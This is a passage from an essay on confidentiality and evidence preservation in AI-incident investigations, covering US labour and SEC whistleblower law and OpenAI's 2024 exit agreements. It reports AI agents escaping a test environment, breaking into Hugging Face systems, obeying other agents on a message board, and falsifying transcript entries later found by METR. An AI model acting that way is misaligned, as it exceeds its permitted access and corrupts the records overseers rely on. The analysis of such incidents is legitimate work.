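On 26 August, Carey (2026) announced in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* that she was asking the Board to overturn Stericycle in a case against Honeywell. Baisden, Primm and Veneman (2026) presume in *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* that she wants to return to the Boeing test. A return to Boeing would probably restore something close to Apogee Retail. For now, regional offices have to apply existing law, and SHRM, an association of personnel managers, stressed on 27 August that the memorandum changed no standard by itself.

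The Board now has a Republican majority, which has begun to undo earlier decisions. In *Lion Elastomers*, on 23 September 2026, it restored a 2020 test that makes it easier to discipline employees for abusive conduct during protected activity. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (1 December 2026), this was the new majority's first change of precedent, and a new member supplied the third vote that the Board traditionally requires for such a change. The National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026) notes that the majority presented its decision as the consequence of an appeals court ruling, not as a choice to overrule anything. The decision is therefore only weak evidence of how the majority will treat a precedent that it has to overturn openly. Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reports another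 decision for an employer, on a rule about the use of company technology, but neither case concerned silence about investigations.

Stericycle thus appears to still be the test in force in December 2026, though there is a fair chance it will not last. A developer writing a policy now would do well to make it lawful under both Stericycle and Apogee Retail. Such a policy would at least have an end date, bind only participants in the investigation, and state explicitly that they may go to government agencies. Securities law separately, and more strictly, prohibits confidentiality terms that impede reports to regulators.

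Employees can't count on a quick answer from the Board either, and the engineer in the invented case has six weeks. According to *Honeywell International, Inc* (Key, 2026), an employee filed the charge in October 2023, the regional office issued a complaint in July 2025, and the trial took place in December 2025.

### Who and what the labour cases leave out

The Act does not protect supervisors, a term that covers people who use their own judgement to assign, direct or discipline others. In the invented case, the manager is almost certainly a supervisor, so the developer could order him to stay silent without satisfying any of these tests. It is less clear whether the researcher who set up the test is a supervisor. A title such as "lead" doesn't settle that, but he may fall outside the Act if he really directs the work of others.

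Protection also depends on the subject of the conversation. In Apogee Retail, the NLRB said that talk about discipline is protected when it looks towards group action and is more than griping. In Stericycle, it noted that employees are generally protected when they speak to the media about working conditions. How far this protection extends to talk about danger to the public is unsettled. If the engineer and the researcher discuss whether the company is about to blame them for the firewall, they are talking about discipline. If they discuss whether the model will break into hospitals after its release, the subject may be more important, but its link to their own working conditions is weak. They could strengthen that link by objecting that the company requires them to run tests they consider unsafe, but a tribunal might not accept the argument.

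All three decisions concerned theft, harassment or similar misconduct, where someone stood to lose a job. An incident investigation into why an agent left its test environment may threaten nobody's job. In that case, the right to discuss discipline covers less of what witnesses might say, and the employer has weaker reasons to require silence because witnesses have less cause to lie. In the invented case, this changes when the personnel department opens its inquiry into the manager. From then on, witnesses are discussing a colleague's discipline even if they only repeat what they said the week before.

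### The case for a categorical rule

Where the law permits both types of rule, a developer has to choose between them. The usual argument for a categorical rule starts with predictability, because witnesses know before the first interview what they may say and investigators don't have to improvise. But a categorical rule has these advantages only if it is well written. "Keep all investigations confidential" is categorical, yet witnesses can learn very little from it about what they may say. They can learn more from a precise case-by-case instruction, though only once they receive it.

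Speed is a better argument for a categorical rule. On the first day of an incident, the people who would have to write a justification also need to stop the agent and call the owner of the damaged server. The majority in Apogee Retail worried that weighing each case could delay an investigation, exposing the employer to liability. But the justification can be short and cover only a few people. An investigator who can't say in two sentences why three people should stop talking to one another probably doesn't have a reason yet. She can also impose silence for two or three days while she finds out whether there is one, which answers most of the objection that the need is unknown at the outset.

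A categorical rule also applies to everyone on the same terms, so no investigator can silence a junior engineer and leave a vice-president free to talk. Enforcement can still be unequal. Almost every witness will tell a partner or close colleague that the company interviewed them, so a strict rule soon has many violators, and the company can choose which of them to punish. It may well choose someone who was already causing trouble. A case-by-case rule has fewer violators, but it gives someone discretion over whom to silence.

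The most interesting argument for a categorical rule is that if a company imposes silence only on serious inquiries, anyone who hears the instruction can infer that the inquiry is serious, and someone with something to hide may start deleting messages. Suppose that 30% of investigations need silence and that the company judges each one correctly nine times out of ten. It will impose silence rightly on 27% of all investigations and wrongly on 7%. A colleague who hears of the instruction can then raise his estimate that the matter is serious from 30% to 27/34, or about 79%. Under a categorical rule, the instruction would not change his estimate, but in practice he would still learn a good deal from other things, such as who conducts the interviews and whether the security team has copied his laptop. An order to preserve records, given at the start of every investigation, also protects the evidence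 more directly than silence does.

The majority is right that some witnesses want an excuse to say nothing when colleagues press them about an interview. A company can provide one by forbidding employees to press, while leaving the witness free to talk if she prefers. This rule serves the same interest as a confidentiality requirement but is narrower, which makes it the kind of alternative that matters under Stericycle.

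### The case for giving a reason each time

The harm from needless silence is easy to overlook because it comes from conversations that don't happen. In the invented case, if the engineer can't talk to the researcher, she may stay wrong about the cause, or the investigators may never hear the objection that would have corrected their draft. But research on memory has shown that talk between witnesses can also make evidence worse, so preventing a conversation isn't always harmful. The case for openness is therefore stronger when most of the evidence is in logs, which don't change when people discuss them.

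A written reason can also be checked later. If an investigator justifies confidentiality by writing that two witnesses might coordinate their accounts before Friday's interview, a reader can see on Monday that the reason has lapsed. A board committee can read a year of these notes and see whether the company silences people mostly when the findings embarrass it. Many investigators will copy the same paragraph into every file. Anyone who reads two files can spot the copying, but if nobody reads them, the notes only add paperwork. The notes can also do harm, for example when the stated reason reveals who made the report.

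A standing confidentiality rule is open to abuse because it lets the company whose decisions are under examination impose silence without anyone having to ask for it. Requiring a reason in each case makes bad faith more awkward, since someone must put their name to a claim that may turn out to be false. But an investigator who wants to suppress a dispute can nearly always claim a risk to the integrity of the inquiry, and a frightened witness is in no position to challenge that claim. The argument from abuse therefore supports case-by-case justification only if someone outside the investigation can lift the silence.

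### A cost model

A small calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Let *q* be the share of investigations that need silence, *L* the loss when silence is needed but missing, and *C* the loss when silence is imposed but not needed. A company that decides case by case omits needed silence at a rate *e1* and imposes unneeded silence at a rate *e2*. Making each decision adds a further loss *D*.

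A categorical rule never omits silence, so its average cost per investigation is the needless silence alone, (1 − *q*)*C*. A case-by-case rule costs *q*·*e1*·*L* for the omissions, (1 − *q*)·*e2*·*C* for the needless silence that remains, and *D* for deciding. The case-by-case rule is cheaper when

(1 − *q*)(1 − *e2*)*C* > *q*·*e1*·*L* + *D*.

The left side is the loss from needless silence that the company avoids by deciding case by case, and the right side is the added loss from doing so. With the invented values *L* = 100, *C* = 20, *e1* = *e2* = 0.1 and *D* = 3, if 30% of investigations need silence, the left side is 12.6 and the right side is 6, so deciding case by case is better. If 80% need it, the figures are 3.6 and 11, so the categorical rule is better. The two approaches are equally good at *q* = 15/28, or about 54%.

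| Investigations | Cost of categorical rule | Cost of case-by-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30% need silence | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| 80% need silence | 4.0 | 11.4 |
| An equal mix of both groups | 9.0 | 9.4 |

The Board's majorities in 2015 and 2019 can be read as disagreeing about these quantities. The claim in Apogee Retail that an employer can't recognise the need for silence at the outset implies that *e1* is high. With *q* at 0.3, the case-by-case rule is better until the company misses 32% of the cases that need silence, a high rate but not an implausible one for decisions made on the first day. The finding that the effect on employees is "comparatively slight" implies that *C* is low. If *C* is below about 9.5, the categorical rule is better even at *q* = 0.3.

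No one has measured any of these quantities for AI developers, and the company estimating them has a stake in the result. It bears *L* and *D*, while much of *C* falls on employees and on outsiders who would have benefited from an earlier warning. A developer that counts only the effects on itself will set *C* close to zero, and its calculation will then favor the categorical rule at every value of *q*.

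The model's largest omission is the effect of a standing rule before any investigation begins. An engineer who knows that a report will bar her from discussing the matter may decide not to report, or may talk to her friends first and report later. The model counts losses per investigation, so it leaves out investigations that never start. Suppose this effect adds a loss *K* to the categorical rule for each investigation that takes place. At *q* = 0.8, the categorical rule is ahead by 7.4, so any *K* above 7.4 reverses the result. But the majority in Apogee Retail feared the opposite effect, that people won't come forward unless they can be sure that others will keep quiet. If that effect is larger, *K* is negative. Which effect is larger may differ between an employee reporting harassment, who often wants privacy, and one reporting a dangerous AI model, who often wants colleagues to look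 at the evidence.

The model also assumes that the rule keeps information from spreading. If witnesses talk anyway, or have already talked, the rule prevents only part of *L*, and the advantage of imposing it everywhere shrinks. A single value of *C* also does not distinguish two days of silence about one alert from permanent silence about everything.

### Designs in between

A developer can lower *C* without deciding anything case by case by making the categorical rule expire. Suppose that 12 of the 20 units of *C* arise after the interviews are over, because the silence keeps people from discussing what went wrong and learning from it. If the rule expires when the interviews end, *C* falls to 8, and at *q* = 0.3 the two sides of the inequality become 5.04 and 6. The categorical rule is now slightly better than deciding case by case, whereas before it was clearly worse.

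The result depends on when the silence ends. Apogee Retail allows it to last until the investigation closes, which would be too late in the invented case. The engineer needs to talk to the researcher while the investigators' finding is still a draft, and the text is final by the time the investigation closes. The company also decides when to close it, and could leave it open until after the release. If the silence ended with the last interview, or after fourteen days at the latest, she could compare notes with the researcher and still have about a month. The rule also has to limit extensions, because the personnel department will start a new period of silence when it wants to question the same witnesses about the manager, and the leak inquiry could start a third.

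The second design is a *presumption with recorded exceptions*, where the default can be either silence or openness. If the default is silence, a witness has to ask to be released from it. The engineer would have to tell the investigators that she wants to discuss their draft with the researcher, and perhaps why, which puts her in the position that the Board described in Stericycle. If the default is openness, the investigators have to write down whom they are silencing, about what, why and until when. In the invented case, when they learn of the first alert, they might record that the engineer and the researcher are not to discuss it with the manager until his interview on Thursday. This protects the only evidence he could influence, and the engineer can still discuss the dispute about the transcript without asking permission. But the investigators must notice the problem in time. Nobody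 told the witnesses during the first week not to discuss the alert, so the manager may already know what the others remember.

A developer can also set different defaults for different kinds of investigation. In the table's equal mix, half of the investigations need silence 30% of the time and half need it 80% of the time. Applying either rule to all of them gives an average loss of 9 or more. The average loss falls to 5.7 if the developer decides case by case in the first group, which might be incident investigations, and applies a categorical rule to the second, which might be misconduct investigations. On these numbers, sorting investigations by kind helps far more than choosing the better single rule.

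The invented case is awkward for this design because the same facts come under one kind of inquiry and then the other. The witnesses may talk freely about the weekend until the personnel department opens its file on the manager, and then they must stop. A company that dislikes the engineer's objection could also easily end the discussion by calling the matter misconduct. That would be harder if the rule restricted discussion of specific questions instead of the whole event. While the inquiry into the manager is open, the witnesses would keep quiet about who saw the first alert and what he did about it. They could still discuss why the agent noted that the server was outside its task and continued anyway, which the engineer wants settled before the release.

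## What secrecy does for evidence and what preservation does

Companies usually defend a silence rule, whether categorical or case by case, by saying that it protects the evidence. Evidence can be lost or distorted in at least four ways. A witness can hear a colleague's account and come to remember it as her own. Witnesses can agree on a story. Someone can destroy records. Someone, usually a superior, can pressure a witness to change or withhold an account.

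A silence rule helps against the first two threats because both require a conversation, although people who have decided to lie together will probably ignore it. It does not stop anyone from deleting a file alone, and it helps only a little against pressure on witnesses. If the manager in the invented case urges the researcher to forget about the first alert, he breaks the rule, but the same rule stops the researcher from telling a colleague what the manager did. A direct ban on pressuring witnesses, with a named person they can report pressure to, addresses the problem without that side effect.

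### How witnesses change one another's memories

Psychologists have shown that witnesses can absorb each other's memories. Gabbert, Memon and Allan, in *Memory conformity* (2003), showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, each with details missing from the other. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen, while pairs in a control group were not allowed to, and everyone recalled the event individually. Of the witnesses who had talked, 71% reported something that only their partner could have seen. In the study, people aged 18 to 30 and people aged 60 to 80 were equally susceptible.

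The 71% is a share of witnesses, not of the details they reported. The experimenters also gave every partner something new to pass on, which colleagues who watched the same screen may not have. The borrowed details came from another recording of the same event, so they were not necessarily false, but after the discussion the two accounts were no longer independent.

An example with invented numbers shows how much that loss matters. Suppose investigators think it equally likely that the manager saw the first alert and that he didn't. Each witness has an 80% chance of saying the manager saw it if he did, and a 20% chance if he didn't. One such statement raises the investigators' estimate to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. If the second witness is only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 80%, but investigators who don't know that the two have talked will still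 raise it to 94%.

*The intoxicated co-witness* (Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect. Partners again saw different versions of a filmed crime, and those who discussed it were more likely to recall misleading details than people who recalled it alone. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses’ memories* describes an older experiment in which two people took turns answering questions about a list of words, and whoever answered second leaned strongly towards the first answer. People also adopt a colleague's version more readily when the colleague seems confident or expert, or when disagreeing would have bad consequences for them. All of these conditions are likely when a senior researcher explains the weekend's events to the team that ran the test, so a group debriefing is a poor place to collect first accounts.

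Investigators can spread a false memory too. *Blame Conformity*, a 2015 study of how one witness's false statement can lead another to blame an innocent bystander, notes that witnesses may learn of each other's accounts from the police officer who interviews them. An investigator who opens with "your colleague told us the alert came at noon" can do the same damage as a conversation between the witnesses, and a silence rule that binds only the witnesses doesn't prevent this.

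Discussion can also improve testimony. *Recounting a Common Experience*, a 2018 study of witness pairs, criticises the usual advice to keep witnesses apart because it rests on experiments that looked for the harms of discussion and not its benefits. When Vredeveldt and colleagues interviewed witnesses in pairs, discussion made the testimony more accurate by removing errors. The results probably differ partly because of how the experiments were designed. When experimenters show partners conflicting videos, some of what the partners tell each other will be wrong, whereas two engineers who saw the same alert may be able to correct each other. The effect may depend on whether a witness hears correct or false information, so Bartlett, Albery and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of alcohol and co-witness information on memory reports*, used a witness statement that contained both.

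These experiments used filmed crimes or lists of words. The engineer in the invented case has to remember a weekend of her own work and can look much of it up. She may be harder to mislead about what she did herself than about what she saw in a video, but we can't tell that from the experiments.

For an internal investigation, they support keeping witnesses apart until someone has recorded their first accounts, and not much longer. Once the engineer's statement is dated, the investigators can see whether she changes it after talking to the researcher, and can ask her why. Witnesses who want to align their stories can no longer change their first accounts unnoticed. The invented case has three witnesses, so two days of silence would be enough. After that, the investigators could bring the engineer and the researcher together to sort out their differences.

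### Preserving machine records

Machines produce much of the evidence in an AI incident. Agents' transcripts include their tool calls, which are instructions to other software, and the replies. Access logs show which account opened what and when. Investigators need checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, to run it again and see whether it repeats the behaviour. Talking about the incident can't alter these records, but they are lost when a log reaches its scheduled deletion date, new data overwrites old, or someone repairs a machine.

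Repairs are the hardest of these to postpone. In July 2026, OpenAI reimaged the compromised machines it knew of, replacing their contents with a clean system. Reimaging is sound containment, but it erases any traces that nobody has copied. OpenAI's responders did copy some data first, including the publicly accessible files whose credentials linked its investigation to Hugging Face's. If they had deleted those files to end the exposure without copying them, they would have destroyed the evidence of that link.

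Preservation begins with a *preservation order*, which lawyers call a legal hold. It is an instruction to keep all records that may bear on an investigation. A usable order specifies the event, period and kinds of record it covers, and who can lift it. It goes to the witnesses and to the administrators of the storage, logging and chat systems, who have to switch off automatic deletion. If the investigators suspect that someone wants to delete files, the administrators should copy them before that person receives the order. The order does not have to forbid anyone to talk about the investigation.

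The next step is a snapshot, a copy of the relevant systems at one moment. In the invented case, the snapshot must include the firewall settings, because the draft findings blame the firewall and somebody will correct them by Monday afternoon. It must also include the transcripts of agents that found the firewall open and did not go through. If the developer keeps only the transcript of the agent that did, it cannot show the engineer that her example was the exception.

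The investigators then compute a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256, a common function). Changing even one character of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without altering its SHA-256 hash. If the investigators store the hashes where the files' custodians can't edit them, anyone can recompute them a year later and see whether a file has changed. This check can't show what happened to a file before its hash was first computed.

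The hashed files become a master copy that nobody may edit, and the investigators work from duplicates. An access log records everyone who opens or copies the master, and nobody whose conduct is in question should control the log. These restrictions keep the evidence intact and limit who learns the reporter's name, without restricting what witnesses may say about their own work.

Restricting a model, unlike restricting a log, can prevent investigators from testing what the agent would have done in other situations. A transcript shows only what it did in one. After the attack, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the main model's family to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. A developer has good reason to lock away a model that has just broken into another company, but the restriction meant that METR could not question the model that had done most of the damage.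 OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

While the administrators make their copies, the investigators should interview the witnesses separately. Each witness should describe events from memory before looking at the logs. Reading a log entry can create a false memory, just as talking to a colleague can, and if she sees the entry first, the investigators lose the chance to learn anything that contradicts it.

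### Messages that disappear

Chats are often the only record of what people knew and decided, and many chat systems can delete messages automatically after a set time. Security staff have reason to recommend automatic deletion for ordinary use, because an intruder can't steal a message that no longer exists. Old chats contain passwords, descriptions of unrepaired flaws, and remarks that would help an attacker impersonate a colleague. Intruders do get into these systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they accessed Hugging Face's internal messaging platform.

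Once an investigation starts, automatic message deletion destroys evidence. In January 2024 the Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that they were adding disappearing messages and collaboration tools, naming Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal, to their standard demands for documents, including grand jury subpoenas. They warned that failing to produce such messages might lead to obstruction of justice charges. According to the law firm Covington (2024), the agencies were concerned that companies were not preserving or producing certain kinds of documents. The Justice Department has since archived the announcement with a warning that it may be outdated, but the agencies presented the duty to preserve such messages as longstanding.

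The duty to preserve records can begin before any official demand arrives. US courts expect a company to keep relevant records once it can reasonably foresee litigation, and federal obstruction law also covers destroying records in contemplation of a federal investigation. If an agent has read files on another company's server, the developer should foresee both. The developer in the invented case should therefore suspend automatic deletion on Monday, before it knows who was at fault.

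Telling employees to keep their messages may not be enough. According to a 2023 federal court ruling in litigation over Google's Play Store, quoted in a JD Supra commentary, Google was able to preserve internal chats and had told employees to do so, but never checked whether they did. *Grasping Ephemeral Messages* (2025), by the consultancy Secretariat, defines a messaging system as "ephemeral" if the company can't systematically enforce a hold without the user's help. Employees' private phones meet this definition even if nobody has set a deletion timer, which would include the phones with the Signal chats that OpenAI examined in its leak investigation. The definition is useful because it focuses on who controls the messages, and a permanent archive on a phone that its owner can wipe puts evidence at greater risk than a timer that an administrator can quickly stop for everyone.

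US agencies do not all treat such messages alike. Under Justice Department guidance from 2023, as summarised by National Law Review, prosecutors assessing a company consider whether its messaging policy suits its risks and business needs, whether business messages remain accessible and can be preserved, and whether the company has communicated and enforced the policy. The law firm Vinson & Elkins says prosecutors are supposed to judge each company individually, and contrasts this with the Securities and Exchange Commission's stricter approach. The antitrust division's guidance of November 2024 puts more pressure on companies to prohibit unauthorised apps, according to Brown, a partner at the consultancy HKA. He also says the Commission's campaign against unapproved channels has led to more than $600 million in civil penalties. That campaign concerned financial firms with special record-keeping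 duties, so the sum is weak evidence of an AI developer's exposure.

Murphy (2025), in *10 Reasons Why DOJ’s Foray Into Ephemeral Messaging Is Misguided*, objects that prosecutors are using compliance guidance to control how people communicate at work and are turning workplaces into a "surveillance state". This is a serious objection to routine archiving. If a company archives every remark forever, employees who doubt a safety decision will be careful where they voice the doubt, and the archive may later help the company find out who complained. The objection is weaker when a preservation order follows an incident and covers only the people and weeks involved.

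A developer can protect confidentiality and still preserve evidence by letting routine chats expire on a published schedule, which administrators can suspend, and by keeping decisions about tests and alerts in a channel where messages are never deleted. If staff instead agree in a disappearing chat on Saturday to let a test run, the messages may be gone by the time an engineer finds an intrusion on Monday, and a preservation order can't bring them back.

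### What the Hugging Face inquiry had to work with

Secrecy can also damage evidence by hiding what is missing. An outsider who doesn't know which records exist can't ask for the ones a company has lost, deleted or left out. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows how large the gaps in the records can be even when the company cooperates.

OpenAI first gave METR about 80 transcripts and then, on request, about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion's known steps. METR tested the selection against the agents' message board. It drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack. METR traced three of them, and OpenAI traced six with a more thorough search. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25%. Allowing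 for agents that the search had missed, the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI invited METR back and gave it 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. METR already had some of these transcripts. This time METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and the likely author of six more.

| METR's visit | Transcripts | Estimated coverage |
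|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% of activity on the main message board |

The larger set changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified entries in some of the transcripts. It found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all obvious, small-scale tests, and could not exclude subtler changes. Gossip can't change machine records, but the machine under investigation may have tampered with them. The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that held the board. METR considers it unlikely that they altered the board materially. A hash computed on 20 July could not have shown whether they did, because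 any alteration would have come earlier.

The transcripts also had more mundane gaps. Most lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the software environments had reset themselves. They also did not show when individual actions took place, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

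The record is thinnest for the weeks before the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but it saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so Fortune's description is close to what happened in practice. OpenAI told METR that a switch to a fresh installation on 6 July had erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI's report states that the company preserved the old installation's storage on 5 July, and it quotes a message from 12 May. Both statements can be true if the switch cleared only the live system, but METR could not check this because it had no access to the old storage.

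METR could discover the missing 70% because it had access to two records of the same events. A company that wanted to mislead an assessor could withhold the second record, or keep only the transcripts that fit its explanation. A company can make this harder to do by giving its board or an outside assessor a list of hashes of all preserved files on the first day. The hashes of long transcripts reveal practically nothing about their contents, but whoever holds the list can tell if a file later goes missing. The list cannot reveal files that the company deleted before making it.

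Even with a complete set of records, investigators need people to explain them. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand how the company had assembled the data. One mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed instructions from strangers on a message board. METR had also mistaken an agent's name, which kept appearing on the board, for a stage in a joint project, and learned what it was only on its third visit. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and they ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

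The most important missing fact may be known to someone nobody has thought to interview. OpenAI's response leaders missed the significance of the message board, although more than a month earlier, around 26 May, an internal team had observed an agent using one and reaching the internet without permission. Ordinary distance between teams may explain this, with no silence rule involved. But a silence rule makes such gaps harder to close, because people often realise they know something useful only when they hear what a colleague is investigating. A developer can tell all its technical staff what an inquiry is about and ask anyone who has seen something similar to come forward, while the investigators keep witness statements confidential.

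## Confidentiality terms that obstruct reports to authorities

A developer that wants independent first accounts from three witnesses only has to stop them from talking to one another for a couple of days. Companies often write much broader terms, such as a ban on discussing the matter with anyone, which includes the government. In the United States, that wording can be illegal even if nobody obeys it and the company never enforces it.

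### Rule 21F-17

The best-developed law on this comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on selling shares and other investments. In 2010 Congress set up a programme that pays people for reporting violations of securities law, and a year later the SEC added Rule 21F-17 to stop anyone from blocking those reports. Under the current text in the government's online regulations (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*), "no person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible violation. This bars enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, except for agreements about information tied to a lawyer's representation of a client. If an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff may talk to her without asking the company's lawyers for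 permission.

"No person" is broad enough to include companies whose shares don't trade on an exchange. The SEC (2023) announced a settlement with one such company, the energy and technology company Monolith Resources, over its agreements with departing staff. The rule also binds individuals, so the manager in the invented case would probably break it himself if he threatened to have the engineer fired for calling the SEC.

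Some lawyers doubt that the SEC had the power to write such a broad rule, since the statute behind it is narrower. National Law Review found one decision on the point, in which a federal court in New York rejected the argument. The argument would be a weak defence anyway for a developer that restricts its own employees, because the statute most plainly protects employees.

A more serious limit is that the rule covers only reports of possible securities violations, and a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. But a developer that sells shares, publicly or privately, is not allowed to mislead buyers. If the developer in the invented case assures investors that its test environment is sealed after an agent has escaped from it, the engineer may well be able to report a possible securities violation to the SEC. To report the danger itself, she has to rely on other laws, including the new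 ones on AI.

### The KBR order

The closest precedent for a silence rule in an internal investigation is the SEC's April 2015 order against KBR, a Houston engineering and technology company. When KBR investigated employees' complaints of illegal or unethical conduct, its investigators had witnesses sign a form at the start of the interview. According to *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), the form left a witness "prohibited from discussing any particulars regarding this interview", or the subject matter discussed in it, without "the prior authorization of the Law Department". Witnesses who talked without authorisation risked discipline, including dismissal. KBR's policy did not require the form, which was an enclosure in the investigators' manual.

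The SEC knew of no case in which KBR's confidentiality form had stopped an employee from contacting the agency, or in which KBR had tried to enforce it. The SEC still found a violation, because witnesses needed approval from the company's lawyers before discussing their interviews and could be fired for not getting it. KBR paid $130,000 and neither admitted nor denied the findings. In a press release, *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), the SEC warned that any company's blanket ban on witnesses discussing their interviews could discourage reports. Its head of enforcement, Andrew Ceresney, objected in particular to requiring employees to notify the company before contacting the SEC.

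KBR corrected the form by adding a paragraph that allows witnesses to report possible violations of federal law to any government agency, such as the Justice Department, the SEC, Congress and inspectors general. Witnesses need no permission and are "not required to notify the company" that they have reported. KBR apparently kept the original ban on conversations with everyone else, and the SEC accepted that. Labour law governs whether a company may stop witnesses from talking to colleagues.

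The order shows that wording alone can break the rule, as it can in labour law. This is harsh on careless drafters, but requiring proof that a form prevented reports would work badly, because the SEC wouldn't hear from the people who obeyed it.

The order has weaknesses as a precedent. It is a settlement whose findings bind nobody else, and few large companies would spend years in court to avoid paying $130,000. A developer could also argue that its own case is different, because the SEC pointed out that KBR's investigations had included allegations of securities violations, whereas an incident investigation may concern a technical matter such as a firewall. That argument is risky, because a form signed on the first day covers whatever comes up later, including a witness's remark about what the company told investors.

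The SEC has kept bringing such cases. In 2021, according to JD Supra, it settled with a brokerage that had more than 600 registered representatives. For about four years, the firm's compliance manual had forbidden employees to communicate with any regulator without prior approval from the legal or compliance department.

### Permission to report, but not to be paid

A clause can expressly allow reports and still violate the rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), an order of 22 May, concerned severance agreements that the shoe retailer offered departing staff. The agreements allowed signatories to file a charge with the SEC or take part in its investigations, but required them to give up any whistleblower award. About 148 people signed between July 2020 and June 2024. The SEC was again unaware of anyone the clause had deterred or any attempt to enforce it. Foot Locker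 agreed to pay $148,000, or about $1,000 for each agreement.

Monolith's agreements had the same defect. They began with seemingly standard whistleblower language, as the law firm alert *Think Because You Are a Private Company* describes it, but then took away the right to recover money. In large cases, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects. An engineer who expects never to work in her field again may be unable to afford to report without that money.

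Foot Locker began removing the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but it used several templates and missed some of them. AI developers that have grown quickly are likely to have the same problem with old forms. They also can't assume that the SEC has lost interest in such terms. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) describes the Foot Locker case as the first under the rule since Paul Atkins became chair, after many under his predecessor, Gary Gensler.

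### OpenAI's agreements of 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the employee had seven days to sign, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, the company changed its approach and told him that without a signature he could not take part in future sales of employees' shares, which may be the only way to turn shares in a private company into money.

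Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. Gizmodo took this to suggest that he did know, though he could have approved the documents without reading every clause. OpenAI did not answer directly when Vox asked about this. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

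Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, according to CNBC. It also removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, except those who had negotiated a matching promise from OpenAI.

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them much because it concentrates on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

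- to make no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism through people's equity;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with these bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

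The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would judge whether the other processes had failed, and might mistake losing an argument for such a failure. The signatories partly conceded this, agreeing that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. But they set no deadline after which an employee could treat an unanswered complaint as a failure, and the engineer in the invented case has six weeks.

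Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs* reports that whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC that June, followed by a letter that became public in July. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* dates the letter to 1 July and says it was written for "one or more" anonymous people. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had no exemption for reports to the SEC, required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to the authorities, and made employees waive whistleblower awards. If they described the agreements correctly, the consent requirement had the same fault as KBR's form, and the waiver was like Foot Locker's.

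OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already made important changes to its exit papers. Both sides could have been right about the documents they meant. An employee whose contract prohibits a disclosure that company policy permits will probably obey the contract, especially if she believes her equity depends on it.

In August 2024, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked Altman how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had agreed. Under the KBR order, a company may not require employees to get permission before reporting to the SEC. OpenAI's current policy on raising concerns requires no such permission.

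No SEC penalty or public finding against OpenAI over these agreements is known as of December 2026. The SEC had responded to the complaint by July 2024, but Engadget had no details of the response. If Foot Locker was the first case under Atkins, the SEC brought none against OpenAI between his arrival and May 2026. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the agreements were lawful, because the SEC does not normally announce when it drops an inquiry.

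### The immunity for trade secrets

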